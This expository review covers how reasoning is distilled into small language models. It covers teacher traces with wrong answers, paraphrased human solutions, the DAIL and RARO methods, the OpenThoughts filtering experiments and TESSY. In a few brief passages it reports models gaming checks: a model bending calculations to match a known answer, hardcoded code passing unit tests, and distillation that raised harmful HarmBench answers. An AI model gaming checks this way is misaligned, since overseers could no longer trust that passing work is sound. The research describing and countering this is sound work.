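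Qwen is the exception in mathematics. It scored highest on MATH when trained on human solutions, though by only a few points, and the source of the solutions made no difference on GSM8K. With larger Qwen models as teachers, it scored between 54 and 56 percent on MATH, about the same as with human solutions. The team's explanation is that Qwen had already seen so much mathematics that it had little left to gain. On MBPP, it scored almost twenty points higher when trained on the teacher's text than on human solutions.

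Each score is the highest that the student reached on the test at any checkpoint, which inflates all the scores. Averaged over the checkpoints, Llama's results on MATH are 17 percent with human solutions, 15 with wrong answers and 18 with right ones, so its apparent benefit from wrong answers on MATH is doubtful. Gemma's benefit is better supported. Over five training runs with different random seeds, it averaged 16.2 percent on MATH with human solutions, 18.3 with wrong answers and 22.3 with right ones, and the standard deviations were below one point.

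The columns also cover somewhat different problems. On MATH there were 7,500 human solutions, but the teacher produced right answers to only 5,809 problems and wrong answers to 6,076, so the right-answer set leaves out the hardest problems and the wrong-answer set the easiest. The team used equal numbers of examples from each source on GSM8K (594) and MBPP (354), and the teacher's advantage was generally larger there.

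### The same solution in a model's words

Chandra and colleagues attribute the result mainly to familiarity. They describe text with a low starting loss as close to the student's own distribution, meaning that it resembles what the student would write by itself. For Gemma-2-2B, the teacher's wrong answers had almost the same low starting loss as its right ones, at 0.58.

Some of the difference may come from notation. The human solutions in GSM8K repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, a markup meant for an external calculator, and the worked examples in the team's prompts keep it. If the training set also kept it, part of the student's training went toward learning to reproduce the markup.

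To test the explanation, the team had the teacher rewrite the human solutions in its own style, keeping the logical steps and the answer. One problem was to find the probability that a random point in a square of side 4 lies within one unit of the centre. Both versions divide the area of the circle, π, by the area of the square, 16, but the rewritten one is chattier and includes the phrase "imagine a circle".

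| Task | Student | Human solutions | Human solutions, paraphrased | Teacher, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Gemma 2B | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| MATH500 | Gemma 9B | 30 | 37 | 34 |
| MBPP | Gemma 2B | 22 | 28 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama 8B | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 46 | 47 |

Paraphrasing the human solutions helped every student. Gemma-2-9B did better on the paraphrases than on anything the teacher wrote alone, which suggests that the human mathematics was at least as good as the teacher's and that the original wording had limited the student's performance. On MBPP, the instructions required the teacher to preserve the program's exact logic, and the change in style alone closed 18 points of Qwen's 19-point gap.

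Paraphrasing hardly changed familiarity as measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. For the MATH solutions, perplexity fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. This lowered the loss by 0.03, about a tenth of the original difference between human and teacher text, yet paraphrasing brought half of the gain for Gemma-2-2B, so something else probably contributed. In the example about the square, the paraphrased solution ends with the exact sentence that the test prompt requires for the final answer, while the human one ends with a boxed fraction. A student trained on paraphrases may therefore make fewer format mistakes. This can't explain the results on MBPP, where the output is a program scored by whether it passes tests.

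Familiar text isn't sufficient either. The team mixed an increasing proportion of the teacher's deliberately flawed solutions with its correct ones. In one problem, a recipe needs 24 lemons for 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4 and arrives at 9.26 instead of 3.

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Starting loss | Gemma 2B on MATH500 |
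|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 23 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 18 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 14 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 12 |
| 100% | 0.59 | 8 |
| Human solutions | 0.86 | 17 |

The student still matched the one trained on correct human solutions when a quarter of its examples were flawed. When all of them were flawed, it scored below the 12 percent it had reached with no training and no examples. The starting loss was nearly the same for all of these datasets, so it can't predict which ones will help. Familiar wording makes a solution easier to learn from, but the student still needs the steps to be sound.

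### Why a wrong answer can still teach

Unlike the flawed solutions, which did harm, ordinary solutions with wrong answers helped, because they usually contain one or two mistakes in an otherwise reasonable argument. One MATH problem is to count the ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. The teacher's wrong solution correctly splits the problem into three cases, in which the student takes both mathematics courses, only algebra or only geometry. The first case gives 3 ways. In each of the others, the student must pick two of the three remaining subjects, which also gives 3 ways, but the teacher wrote 6 and so got a total of 15 instead of 9.

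Another of the teacher's solutions to this problem reached the right answer by luck. It counted the case with both mathematics courses three times, never considered programmes with only one of them, and got 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. A filter that checks only final answers keeps this solution and discards the better solution.

Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with right answers and ten with wrong answers from each teacher to check the reasoning. For one teacher, four of the solutions with right answers contained faulty reasoning, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems. For a Qwen teacher with 14 billion parameters, the numbers were two and seven. Twenty solutions per teacher is a very small sample, and what counts as minor is a matter of judgment, but the results suggest that the two sets differ less in reasoning than in their final answers.

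A solution may correctly split a count into separate cases but give 6 instead of 3 for the number of ways to choose two things from three. The training loss counts every token, and most tokens in such a solution belong to valid steps. Many other training problems also involve splitting a count into cases, so those examples reinforce the method, while other examples contradict the error.

The same holds for long traces. Du and colleagues trained their student on 50 QwQ traces with wrong answers. It scored 21.2 percent on single attempts and 33.6 percent on the vote, at least as well as with right answers. The difficulty of the problems made little difference in this experiment, as sets of traces from easy, medium and hard problems all brought the student to between 19 and 21 percent. Traces with wrong answers may still have an indirect advantage, because they come disproportionately from hard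 problems, on which a model tries more approaches.

Correctness matters much more on Countdown, where students trained on correct solutions scored roughly twice as high as those trained on wrong ones. A Countdown solution is almost entirely a matter of choosing the right operations in the right order, so an attempt that misses the target contains little else to learn from. Even there, training on wrong solutions worked better than putting four examples in the prompt. The value of filtering out wrong answers thus depends on how much of a failed solution is reusable. The next section covers larger tests of this with long traces.

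### How good was the human data?

The main objection to both experiments is that they used weak examples of human work. The MATH solutions are answer keys for competition students, paid contractors wrote the GSM8K solutions to be clear, and crowd workers wrote the MBPP programs. None of these writers was trying to show how to search for a solution. The volunteers in the Nvidia experiment were, but they produced only 50 texts and were told not to write like the models whose traces work best.

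The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that existing kinds of human solutions are poor material for next-token imitation. A fair test of the best human data would need hundreds of records of experts talking or writing as they solve problems, with their mistakes left in. A large laboratory could afford a thousand of these records, even at the specialist's price in the previous section. Du and colleagues remain optimistic that carefully prepared human reasoning could have the same effect as model traces, and they released all four versions for others to build on.

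Another option is to keep the expert's finished solution and have a model fill in what the solution leaves out. This is most attractive for problems that no available teacher model can solve, because none can supply a correct trace.

### Adding the missing reasoning

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, started with 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Fine-tuning the model directly on human solutions from a wiki for competition students made it worse, as in the other experiments. The researchers attribute this to "didactic shortcuts", such as stating that the quadratic formula gives a certain root and leaving the calculation to the reader.

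Their method, DAIL, has the student fill these gaps itself. The student receives the problem and the expert's solution, and has to write out a full derivation as if it were solving the problem for the first time. These derivations are on average four times as long as the expert solutions. Like paraphrases, they put expert content in the student's own style, but they also add steps.

A model that knows the result can cheat, however. It may bend a calculation until it produces the number in the expert's solution, and a student trained on such text learns to do the same. DAIL counters this with a second copy of the model that sees only a list of the intermediate results and the final answer, and so tends to jump from one to the next. At each token the loss is

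D(student, copy with the full solution) − 0.1 × D(student, copy with the bare results)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. The student itself sees only the problem and the text so far. Training moves its predictions towards those of the copy that can follow the whole argument, and slightly away from those of the copy that has to jump.

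| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@128 before | Pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 51.7 | 63.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1 | 4.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8 | 6.4 | 33.5 | 37.8 |

BeyondAIME contains problems as hard as the last few on an AIME paper, and IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad problems with checkable answers. After training on the expert solutions, the model solved 38 of the 60 AIME problems at least once in 128 attempts, up from 31, but its success rate on a single attempt either hardly changed or fell. The training gave it more ways to reach an answer but did not make it more reliable. This is much more useful to a developer who can check many attempts, for instance in later reinforcement learning, than to a user who reads one reply.

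The expert's text was necessary for this. When the model saw only the final answer and had to invent a justification, training on the result lowered its scores. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, found a related pattern with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. He trained a partner model to write reasoning from the answer, and measured how often that reasoning led the original model to the right result on problems it usually failed. The rate rose from 9 to 45 percent on Countdown, but only from 7 to 15 percent on GSM8K. A Countdown answer reveals much more of the solution because it is a complete arithmetic expression, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. None of the Countdown answers came from people, but the same logic would favour a full expert solution over a key with only numerical answers.

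Mendes and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models, which could already reason at length, on 669 olympiad problems with proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. A program can't check proofs by comparing answers, so ordinary reinforcement learning has no reward to use. After training, the models used half as many tokens and solved about as many test problems as before, counting a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeded. The researchers attribute this to the directness of expert proofs. These models trained on only the first 256 tokens of each expanded solution, so they mostly learned how to begin a solution.

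For open-ended writing, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, searched for the thinking that could have led to an existing good text. Let x be a request, y a finished story or essay and z a possible plan. The method looks for

z* = the z that minimises the perplexity of y given x and z

The search starts with a model-written plan and improves it one segment at a time. For each segment, the model proposes several replacements, and the program keeps the one that makes the finished text most predictable. The prompt includes an instruction not to copy from the text, because a plan containing the whole story would make the story perfectly predictable.

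The team built 20,000 such examples, partly from stories on a Reddit writing forum and from classic literature, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on them. It reports that the resulting model outperformed strong open models and was competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on writing benchmarks. Human writing alone doesn't explain this result, because some of the source texts came from chat datasets that contain models' answers. The team also mixed in about 17,000 distilled traces on mathematics, code and science to preserve the model's general reasoning.

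*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) applies the idea to the much larger body of text used in pre-training. A model writes reasoning to accompany existing documents, and another model trains on both. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that could solve almost no AIME 2024 problems scored about 15 points higher after training on 100 billion tokens of this text, more than anyone could pay experts to annotate.

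### Learning from experts without copying them

A developer can let the student reason in its own way, instead of adding reasoning to the expert's answer, and reward it for reaching an answer as good as the expert's. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because the algorithm infers the reward from examples of expert behaviour.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes RARO, a method that trains one model in two competing roles. The writer reasons about a question and answers it. The critic sees that answer and an expert's, in unknown order, and must pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The critic is rewarded for choosing correctly, and the writer is rewarded when the critic chooses wrongly. Each gets part of the reward for a tie, which keeps training stable once the two answers are equally good. RARO doesn't need a program to check whether answers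 are right. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar method, in which the learned reward can also be used to rank finished solutions and locate errors in them.

The table compares RARO with other ways of using the same demonstrations. The student had 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for poetry and DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems. The poetry column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the student's poem to the human original.

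| Training | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning added by the student | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beat fine-tuning on all three tasks. On Countdown it came within about three points of reinforcement learning with a verifier. There the student also began to test combinations and backtrack, although the demonstrations contained no reasoning. Training with a verifier was still clearly better on DeepMath, and it takes fewer steps when a verifier is available.

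Only the poems are human demonstrations. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown solutions, and for DeepMath the researchers used only reference answers. The poems, about 40,000 of them, came from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a request to fit each one. With these poems, the training method mattered more than anything else in the table, since RARO produced four times as many wins as imitation did from the same human text. But GPT-5 was the only judge, and it rated both a poem's literary quality and how well it fulfilled GPT-5's own request, so human readers might see a smaller improvement.

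In medicine, expert text brought only slight gains. Mendes and colleagues used DAIL to train Qwen2.5-7B on 1,529 examples from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health questions, in which a model grades answers against a rubric. They gave the model both an expert's answer and the grading rubric when it wrote its training text. Although the training text drew on the test's own criteria, the model's overall score on the hardest questions stayed at 0.16. It took more account of the user's circumstances but followed instructions less well.

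Neither the medical nor the poetry experiment includes a student trained on a stronger model's answers to the same requests. Adding one would be simple and would extend the comparison between human and model text to tasks where the student also has to learn style and judgment.

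## OpenThoughts: testing filters and teachers

The experiments on wrong answers in the previous section trained students on at most a few thousand examples. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested filters on a much larger scale in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*. In their project, OpenThoughts, researchers from universities and companies publish open datasets for training reasoning models. They ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to design the third version, OpenThoughts3.

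Each main experiment produced 31,600 training examples. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks, three in mathematics, three in code and two in science. It varied one stage of the process at a time and kept the option with the best average, or one nearly as good, before moving on. The team chose, in turn, where to get questions, how to mix the sources, which questions to keep, how to handle duplicates and how many answers to generate per question, how to filter the answers, and which teacher to use. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning traces until the last stage.

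The team did this separately for mathematics, code and science data, but always tested on all eight benchmarks. A score for mathematics data therefore includes the student's results in code and science. Before any training, the student averaged about 31.

### One question and four answers

An invented question shows how the filters work. How many two-digit numbers are divisible by 3 or 5? There are 30 multiples of 3, 18 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, so the answer is 30 + 18 − 6 = 42.

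Some filters select questions before the teacher answers them. A difficulty filter has a language model rate each question from 1 to 10 and keeps the hardest. The rating model only reads the question, so it can underrate a short question that is hard to solve. A response-length filter has a model answer every question and keeps the questions with the longest answers. Harder questions tend to need longer answers, but so do questions that simply call for a lot of text.

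Deduplication compares questions with each other. OpenThoughts scores a pair as

similarity = 100 × L / (length of the longer question)

where L is the length of the longest series of characters that occurs in both questions in the same order, with gaps allowed. Exact deduplication removes only identical questions, while the fuzzy version removes any pair above a threshold. If the collection also asks about divisibility by 3 or by 7, the two questions differ in one character out of 54 and score 98. A fuzzy filter would drop one of them, although the answers differ.

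The team used the same formula to remove test problems from the training data. It discarded any training example that scored at least 75 against a benchmark question or shared 13 consecutive tokens with one. In a trial with 3,092 deliberately contaminated questions, some of them reworded, the two rules missed only 12, and they wrongly discarded 1.4 percent of 3,000 clean ones. Both rules compare wording, so they would miss "Find how many integers from 10 to 99 are multiples of 3 or 5," which is the same problem as the question above in different words.

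Suppose the question survives and the teacher writes four answers.

| Answer | Method | Result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds the multiples and subtracts the overlap | 42 | 150 |
| B | Same method with a long check, but overlooks 90 as a multiple of 15 | 43 | 900 |
| C | Adds 33 and 19, the multiples below 100, forgets the overlap and subtracts 10 "for the one-digit numbers" | 42 | 120 |
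| D | Lists all the numbers, partly in Chinese, and ends with "forty-two" | 42 | 2,000 |

Different filters would keep different answers.

| Filter | Keeps |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a fixed rule | A, C |
| Majority agreement | A, C, D |
| A careful model as judge | A, D |
| Shorter half | A, C |
| Longer half | B, D |
| One language only | A, B, C |

Answer matching accepts C, whose total is right by luck, and a rule that looks for digits rejects D. Majority agreement doesn't require a known answer, but it would choose 43 if most of the answers contained B's mistake. A judge model can catch C's faulty reasoning if it checks the steps carefully and is good enough at mathematics. Otherwise, it may reject a sound solution that it can't follow. Filters based on length or language don't check whether a solution is correct.

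Unit tests for code can also miss faults. If the task were to write a program that counts such numbers from 10 up to any given limit, a program that always prints 42 would pass if the only limit tested were 99. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) notes that the test runs only the code while the student trains on the whole response, so a correct program followed by unrelated text passes. In a similar mathematics example, the response correctly works out what fraction of a wall someone can paint in nine minutes, then starts discussing spelling.

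### Selecting questions

The choice of questions had a large effect. With code data, the best source gave an average score of 38.8 and the worst gave 21.6, although R1 wrote all the answers. Mixing many sources for variety didn't help, since the two best code sources together gave 41.3 and the top sixteen gave 36.4.

Filters then improved on a random choice of questions from the best sources.

| Data | Random questions | Best question filter | Method |
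|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35.2 | 41.9 | Longest responses from GPT-4.1-mini |
| Code | 39.7 | 43.0 | Difficulty rated by GPT-4o-mini |
| Science | 33.8 | 35.9 | Longest responses from GPT-4.1-mini |

These gains come from the best of about a dozen filters in each field, so chance probably inflates them a little. No single filter was best in every field. Difficulty ratings, the best method for code, gave a mathematics score of only 35.5. The results of filtering by response length depended on which model wrote the responses, and with GPT-4o-mini the mathematics score fell to 6.8, far below the untrained student's. The same filter worked normally on code and science, so something may have gone wrong in that run.

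Teacher models also answer harder questions wrong more often. On mathematics questions from an earlier dataset, R1 was right more than 75 percent of the time at the lowest difficulty rating and less than 57 percent at the highest. Selecting hard questions therefore conflicts with filtering for correct answers, because the filter removes mainly the hard examples that the developer was looking for.

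### Sixteen answers to each question

A training set of 31,600 examples with sixteen answers per question covers only about 2,000 questions, but this hardly lowered the student models' scores. Sixteen answers per question gave a higher average score than one for code (41.3 compared with 39.8, without deduplication) and science (36.2 compared with 35.0, with exact duplicates removed), but a lower one for mathematics (40.1 compared with 41.7).

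Guha and colleagues used sixteen answers per question in all three fields because good questions are scarce and the teacher can always write more answers. Ho and colleagues had earlier found that training on eight solutions per question raised their largest student's score from 60 to 84 percent on Date Understanding, a set of multiple-choice questions about calendar dates. But that student also trained on several times as many examples, whereas the OpenThoughts comparison held the total number of examples fixed.

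### Filtering answers

To test answer filters, the team generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and drew 31,600 examples from what remained. The unfiltered condition used all 63,200, twice as many as the others. The control is random selection, which also used 31,600. The style classifier in the table is a small program trained to distinguish R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's, and it kept those that looked like R1's.

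| Answer filter | Mathematics data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, twice the data | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| One language only | 41.1 | 40.6 | 37.4 |
| Majority agreement | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Style classifier | 40.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| Longest answers | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
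| No long paragraphs | 38.0 | 30.3 | 35.9 |

The standard errors are around half a point and measure only the variation from repeated testing, so many of these differences could be chance. No filter clearly beat keeping every answer, and filtering discards answers the developer has already paid for, so Guha and colleagues dropped it. At the mid-priced teacher's rate in the section on costs, an unfiltered example costs about 5 cents and a filtered one 12.

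Random selection beat every filter in mathematics, but nearly every filter beat random selection in code, where the style classifier matched the unfiltered set with half the examples. So filtering can save training time even when it doesn't raise the final score.

The results for the judge are weak evidence about verification in general. GPT-4o-mini was given the question and the answer but no reference solution, and it is weaker at mathematics than R1. DeepSeek's judge had a reference answer for each problem. On the three mathematics benchmarks, filtering with GPT-4o-mini lowered the score from 64.8 to 61.4, perhaps because it rejected good answers to hard questions.

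The table also covers two rules like those DeepSeek used to make its data readable. Removing answers that mix languages made little difference, but removing answers with long paragraphs lowered scores, mostly on code. DeepSeek may still have been right to want readable traces, but such rules are a poor way to raise scores.

Several smaller experiments tested stricter checks. For code, GPT-4o-mini wrote unit tests for the answers that contained Python. A student trained on 16,000 examples that passed this filter scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, while one trained on 16,000 random examples scored 38.5. In mathematics, the team applied two answer checkers to an earlier OpenThoughts dataset. A student trained on the 114,000 examples that a language model accepted scored 89.0 on MATH500, and one trained on the 83,000 that a rule-based program accepted scored 82.2. The difference in dataset size may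 explain part of that gap. The second student's score fell to 55.0 when the team used a different program to read its answers, so a checker that misreads answers can distort test scores as well as training data.

The effect of filtering may also depend on the student's size. On the same earlier dataset, verification lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1 to 64.5. The main experiments all used the smaller size, so their results on filters may not hold for larger students.

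### Lucky guesses and missing verifiers

In 2022, Ho and colleagues compared answer matching with careful human selection. Their teacher model answered 170 of the Date Understanding training questions correctly. They read those 170 solutions, found faulty or misleading reasoning in 28 percent, and kept the other 123. As a control, they also drew 123 of the 170 at random.

| Training examples | Student with 0.3B parameters | 1.3B | 6.7B |
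|---|---|---|---|
| 170 with the right answer | 17.1 | 38.7 | 60.4 |
| 123 with sound reasoning | 17.1 | 28.8 | 55.0 |
| 123 drawn at random from the 170 | 17.1 | 18.9 | 50.5 |

When the training sets were the same size, the two larger students did better with solutions whose reasoning was sound, while the smallest scored no better than guessing. But keeping the lucky solutions in the training set gave better results than removing them. The test had only 111 questions, so the gaps for the largest student amount to five or six questions each. Lucky answers are also most likely on multiple-choice tests, and much less likely on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

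When no program can check a teacher's answers, agreement among its attempts can sometimes be used to filter them instead. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, five times each. A student trained on the traces that agreed with R1's majority answer reached 81.9 percent accuracy, and one trained on the traces that matched experts' labels reached 82.8 percent. Using the majority answer avoided nearly all the expert labeling. The team didn't train a student on all the traces, so filtering by either method may have been unnecessary.

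A correct answer also doesn't show how the teacher reached it. Some developers give the teacher the known answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it, which produces a correct trace for almost every problem. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this lowered a student's MATH500 score by 16.2 points, compared with an otherwise identical process in which the teacher didn't see the answer. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Telling the teacher to derive the result first recovered about two thirds of the loss. Mendes and colleagues designed DAIL to keep a model from doing the same thing when it expands an expert's solution.

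### QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 as teachers

In the last stage, the team replaced R1 with two smaller reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

| Data | Taught by QwQ-32B | Taught by R1 | Taught by Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 44.2 | 41.6 | 30.6 |
| Code | 44.2 | 42.3 | 29.0 |
| Science | 39.1 | 35.9 | 21.7 |

Guha and colleagues conclude that a better model isn't necessarily a better teacher, because QwQ was the better teacher even though R1 scored higher overall on twelve benchmarks, at 65.3 compared with 64.2. QwQ's advantage as a teacher seems real. The appendix gives lower scores for the students that R1 taught than the paper reports elsewhere, 40.6 with mathematics data and 38.0 with code, which would only widen that advantage. The two scores for R1's student on code differ by more than four points, which also shows how much such results can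 vary.

QwQ scored lower than R1 overall largely because of science. It matched or beat R1 on all five mathematics tests and did slightly better on average on the three code benchmarks used to choose the data, but it scored 69.9 to R1's 92.3 on JEEBench, a set of questions from Indian engineering entrance exams. In each field, the stronger teacher produced the stronger students. When trained on science data, R1's students did slightly better than QwQ's on the science benchmarks, 49.0 to 48.0, but QwQ's students had the higher overall average because they were better at mathematics.

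QwQ's own average on the three mathematics benchmarks was only about one point above R1's, but models trained on QwQ's mathematics traces scored 71.6, while those trained on R1's scored 64.8. Something about QwQ's traces must have made them easier to learn from. The next section discusses possible reasons.

Phi-4's poor results are partly due to a formatting error. It often omitted the marker that tells the testing software where code begins, so its own code scores were close to zero. Its students trained on code data scored 0.5 on the code benchmarks, presumably because they copied the omission.

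### The finished model

The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 are mathematics, 250,000 code and 100,000 science. QwQ generated the answers, and the OpenThoughts team didn't filter them. The table compares the resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, using the team's mid-2025 measurements of both.

| Test | OpenThinker3-7B | DeepSeek's 7B student |
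|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 42.7 | 25.0 |
| MATH500 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 51.7 | 34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.7 | 33.2 |

OpenThoughts didn't use AIME 2025, HMMT or the later LiveCodeBench problems to choose its data, so the lead doesn't come only from tuning to the tests. The reported GPQA gap is probably larger than the real one. DeepSeek measured its own student at 49.1, and another experiment in the OpenThoughts paper, with many more runs, puts it at 48.8.

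OpenThinker3-7B was the best model of its size with open training data at the time, but larger models were well ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 76.3 on AIME 2025 in the team's tests. Newer base models have since done well on some tests with less of the data. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 100,000 of the 1.2 million examples, with part of each trace removed. The model scored 56.4 on GPQA Diamond, above OpenThinker3-7B, but only 52.2 on AIME 2024. The two teams tested their models differently.

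OpenThinker3-7B reasons better than the original Qwen model but also gives more harmful answers, which the eight benchmarks do not measure. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share of fully harmful answers rose from 14.5 percent for the Qwen model to 55.5 percent for OpenThinker3-7B.

### Which parts of a trace to keep

Long traces are expensive to train on, but leaving them out lowers the student's scores. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 OpenThoughts3 examples that averaged 11,600 tokens and removed every trace above a length limit. The student's average on four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 42.3 with a limit of 8,192 tokens and to 34.2 with a limit of 2,048. Some of the drop must come from having fewer examples.

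Removing self-reflection did even more damage, lowering the average to 26.3. The OpenThoughts version cut the traces to 328 tokens on average, so it removed nearly all the reasoning along with phrases such as "but wait". The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Du and colleagues that deleting such phrases barely mattered.

Hwang and colleagues instead kept every example and cut the middle of each trace. They split the traces into steps at the blank lines and removed middle steps containing about a fifth of all tokens. For comparison, they also tested keeping only the beginning or only the end. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH500.

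| Student and data | Full trace | Beginning only | End only | Beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1.1 data | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, OpenThoughts3 | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, OpenThoughts3 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

The beginning of a trace usually sets out the problem and the end puts the answer together, while the middle contains much of the repeated checking and backtracking. The gains are small, and for the largest student most of the gain comes from AIME, where it is little more than one problem out of thirty. It is therefore safer to conclude only that a developer can drop a fifth of each trace without loss. The choice of what to drop still matters, since keeping random steps lowered the largest student's average to 70.9. Having Claude compress the traces lowered it to 60.1, perhaps because rewriting destroyed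 the structure that the student learns from.

The beginning of a trace may also be enough to decide whether to keep it. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) presents a method that looks for difficult examples using the loss on the first 100 tokens, and for varied ones using the first 1,000. On medical and mathematical tests, it outperformed other selection methods by up to 1.7 percent while using 91 percent fewer tokens. The saving probably matters more than the gain, because developers could stop the teacher early on traces they don't intend to use.

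### When to filter

Developers should nearly always select their training questions, and they have to remove test problems from the training data to trust their scores. Discarding wrong answers is harder to justify when a small student is learning mathematics from a good teacher, because the student can also learn from traces with wrong answers.

Filtering answers makes more sense when training time is scarcer than teacher output, when the student is large, or when failed attempts teach little, as on Countdown. Checking for faults that a correct answer can hide, such as unrelated text after the solution or reasoning that starts from the answer, also helps. A developer who uses a model as judge should give it a reference solution where one exists, and should also train a student on a random sample as large as the filtered set to test whether the filter helps.

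## When a stronger teacher makes a student worse

In the OpenThoughts experiments, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the higher-scoring DeepSeek-R1, but students improved with either. A student can also end up worse than it started. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that already reasoned at length, on programming traces from OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After up to nine passes through 80,000 traces, its scores had fallen on all four programming benchmarks. Its scores rose when it was trained on traces that the teacher and student had written in alternating parts, a method called TESSY.

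| Benchmark | Before training | Teacher's traces | TESSY |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, August 2024 to February 2025 | 55.1 | 41.3 | 62.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, February to May 2025 | 49.6 | 36.6 | 55.4 |
| LiveCodeBench-Pro | 25.4 | 22.1 | 36.7 |
| OJBench | 18.8 | 8.7 | 25.4 |

The paper's abstract reports losses of 3.25 percentage points on LiveCodeBench-Pro and 10.02 on OJBench, and gains of 11.25 (11.34 in the results table) and 6.68 points with TESSY. In relative terms, the student lost 13 percent of its score on LiveCodeBench-Pro and more than half on OJBench. The abstract omits the losses on the two ordinary LiveCodeBench sets, which were 13 to 14 points.

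### Writing a trace in turns

Huang and colleagues divide the tokens of a trace into capability tokens, which contain the solution, and style tokens, which convey tone and transitions, such as "wait" or "okay, let's see". In TESSY, the teacher generates the capability tokens and the student generates the style tokens.

1. The student starts the trace and writes up to 20 tokens.
2. A small model looks for the first token that belongs to the solution. The software deletes that token and everything after it.
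3. The teacher continues from the shortened text, again for up to 20 tokens. Another small model looks for the first style token, and the software deletes the text from there.
4. The student takes over again. Whenever there is nothing to delete, the same model simply keeps writing.
5. Once the reasoning is complete, the student writes the final answer alone.

One training problem is to find the fewest moves needed to delete a string when each move removes a palindrome. Working alone, the student introduced an idea with "Alternatively" and then gave a formula that only trims characters from the ends. TESSY keeps that introduction, but the teacher follows it with a better idea, pairing a character with a later one and solving the two remaining pieces separately. The teacher wrote about 78 percent of all tokens.

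The team also tried other divisions of labour. Each cell below gives the student's score on LiveCodeBench-Pro, then on OJBench. The untrained student scored 25.4 and 18.8.

| Author of the reasoning | Teacher's final answer | Student's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 22.1, 8.7 | 24.4, 12.5 |
| Both in turns | 24.4, 11.9 | 36.7, 25.4 |
| Student | 21.4, 14.0 | 26.1, 18.3 |

Only one of the six combinations clearly helped. The gain from alternating the reasoning disappeared when the teacher wrote the final answers. In the bottom right cell, the student wrote five responses to each problem and the teacher picked the best, and scores stayed about the same.

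### Capacity or unfamiliar text

Such losses have two common explanations. The student may lack the capacity to follow the teacher's reasoning. If so, the harm should grow with the teacher's strength and shrink as the student gets larger, and rewording the traces shouldn't help much. Or the text may be too unlike what the student would write, as with the human-written solutions discussed earlier. In that case, a related teacher should do less harm even if it is very large, rewording should help, and an unfamiliar teacher should harm large students too.

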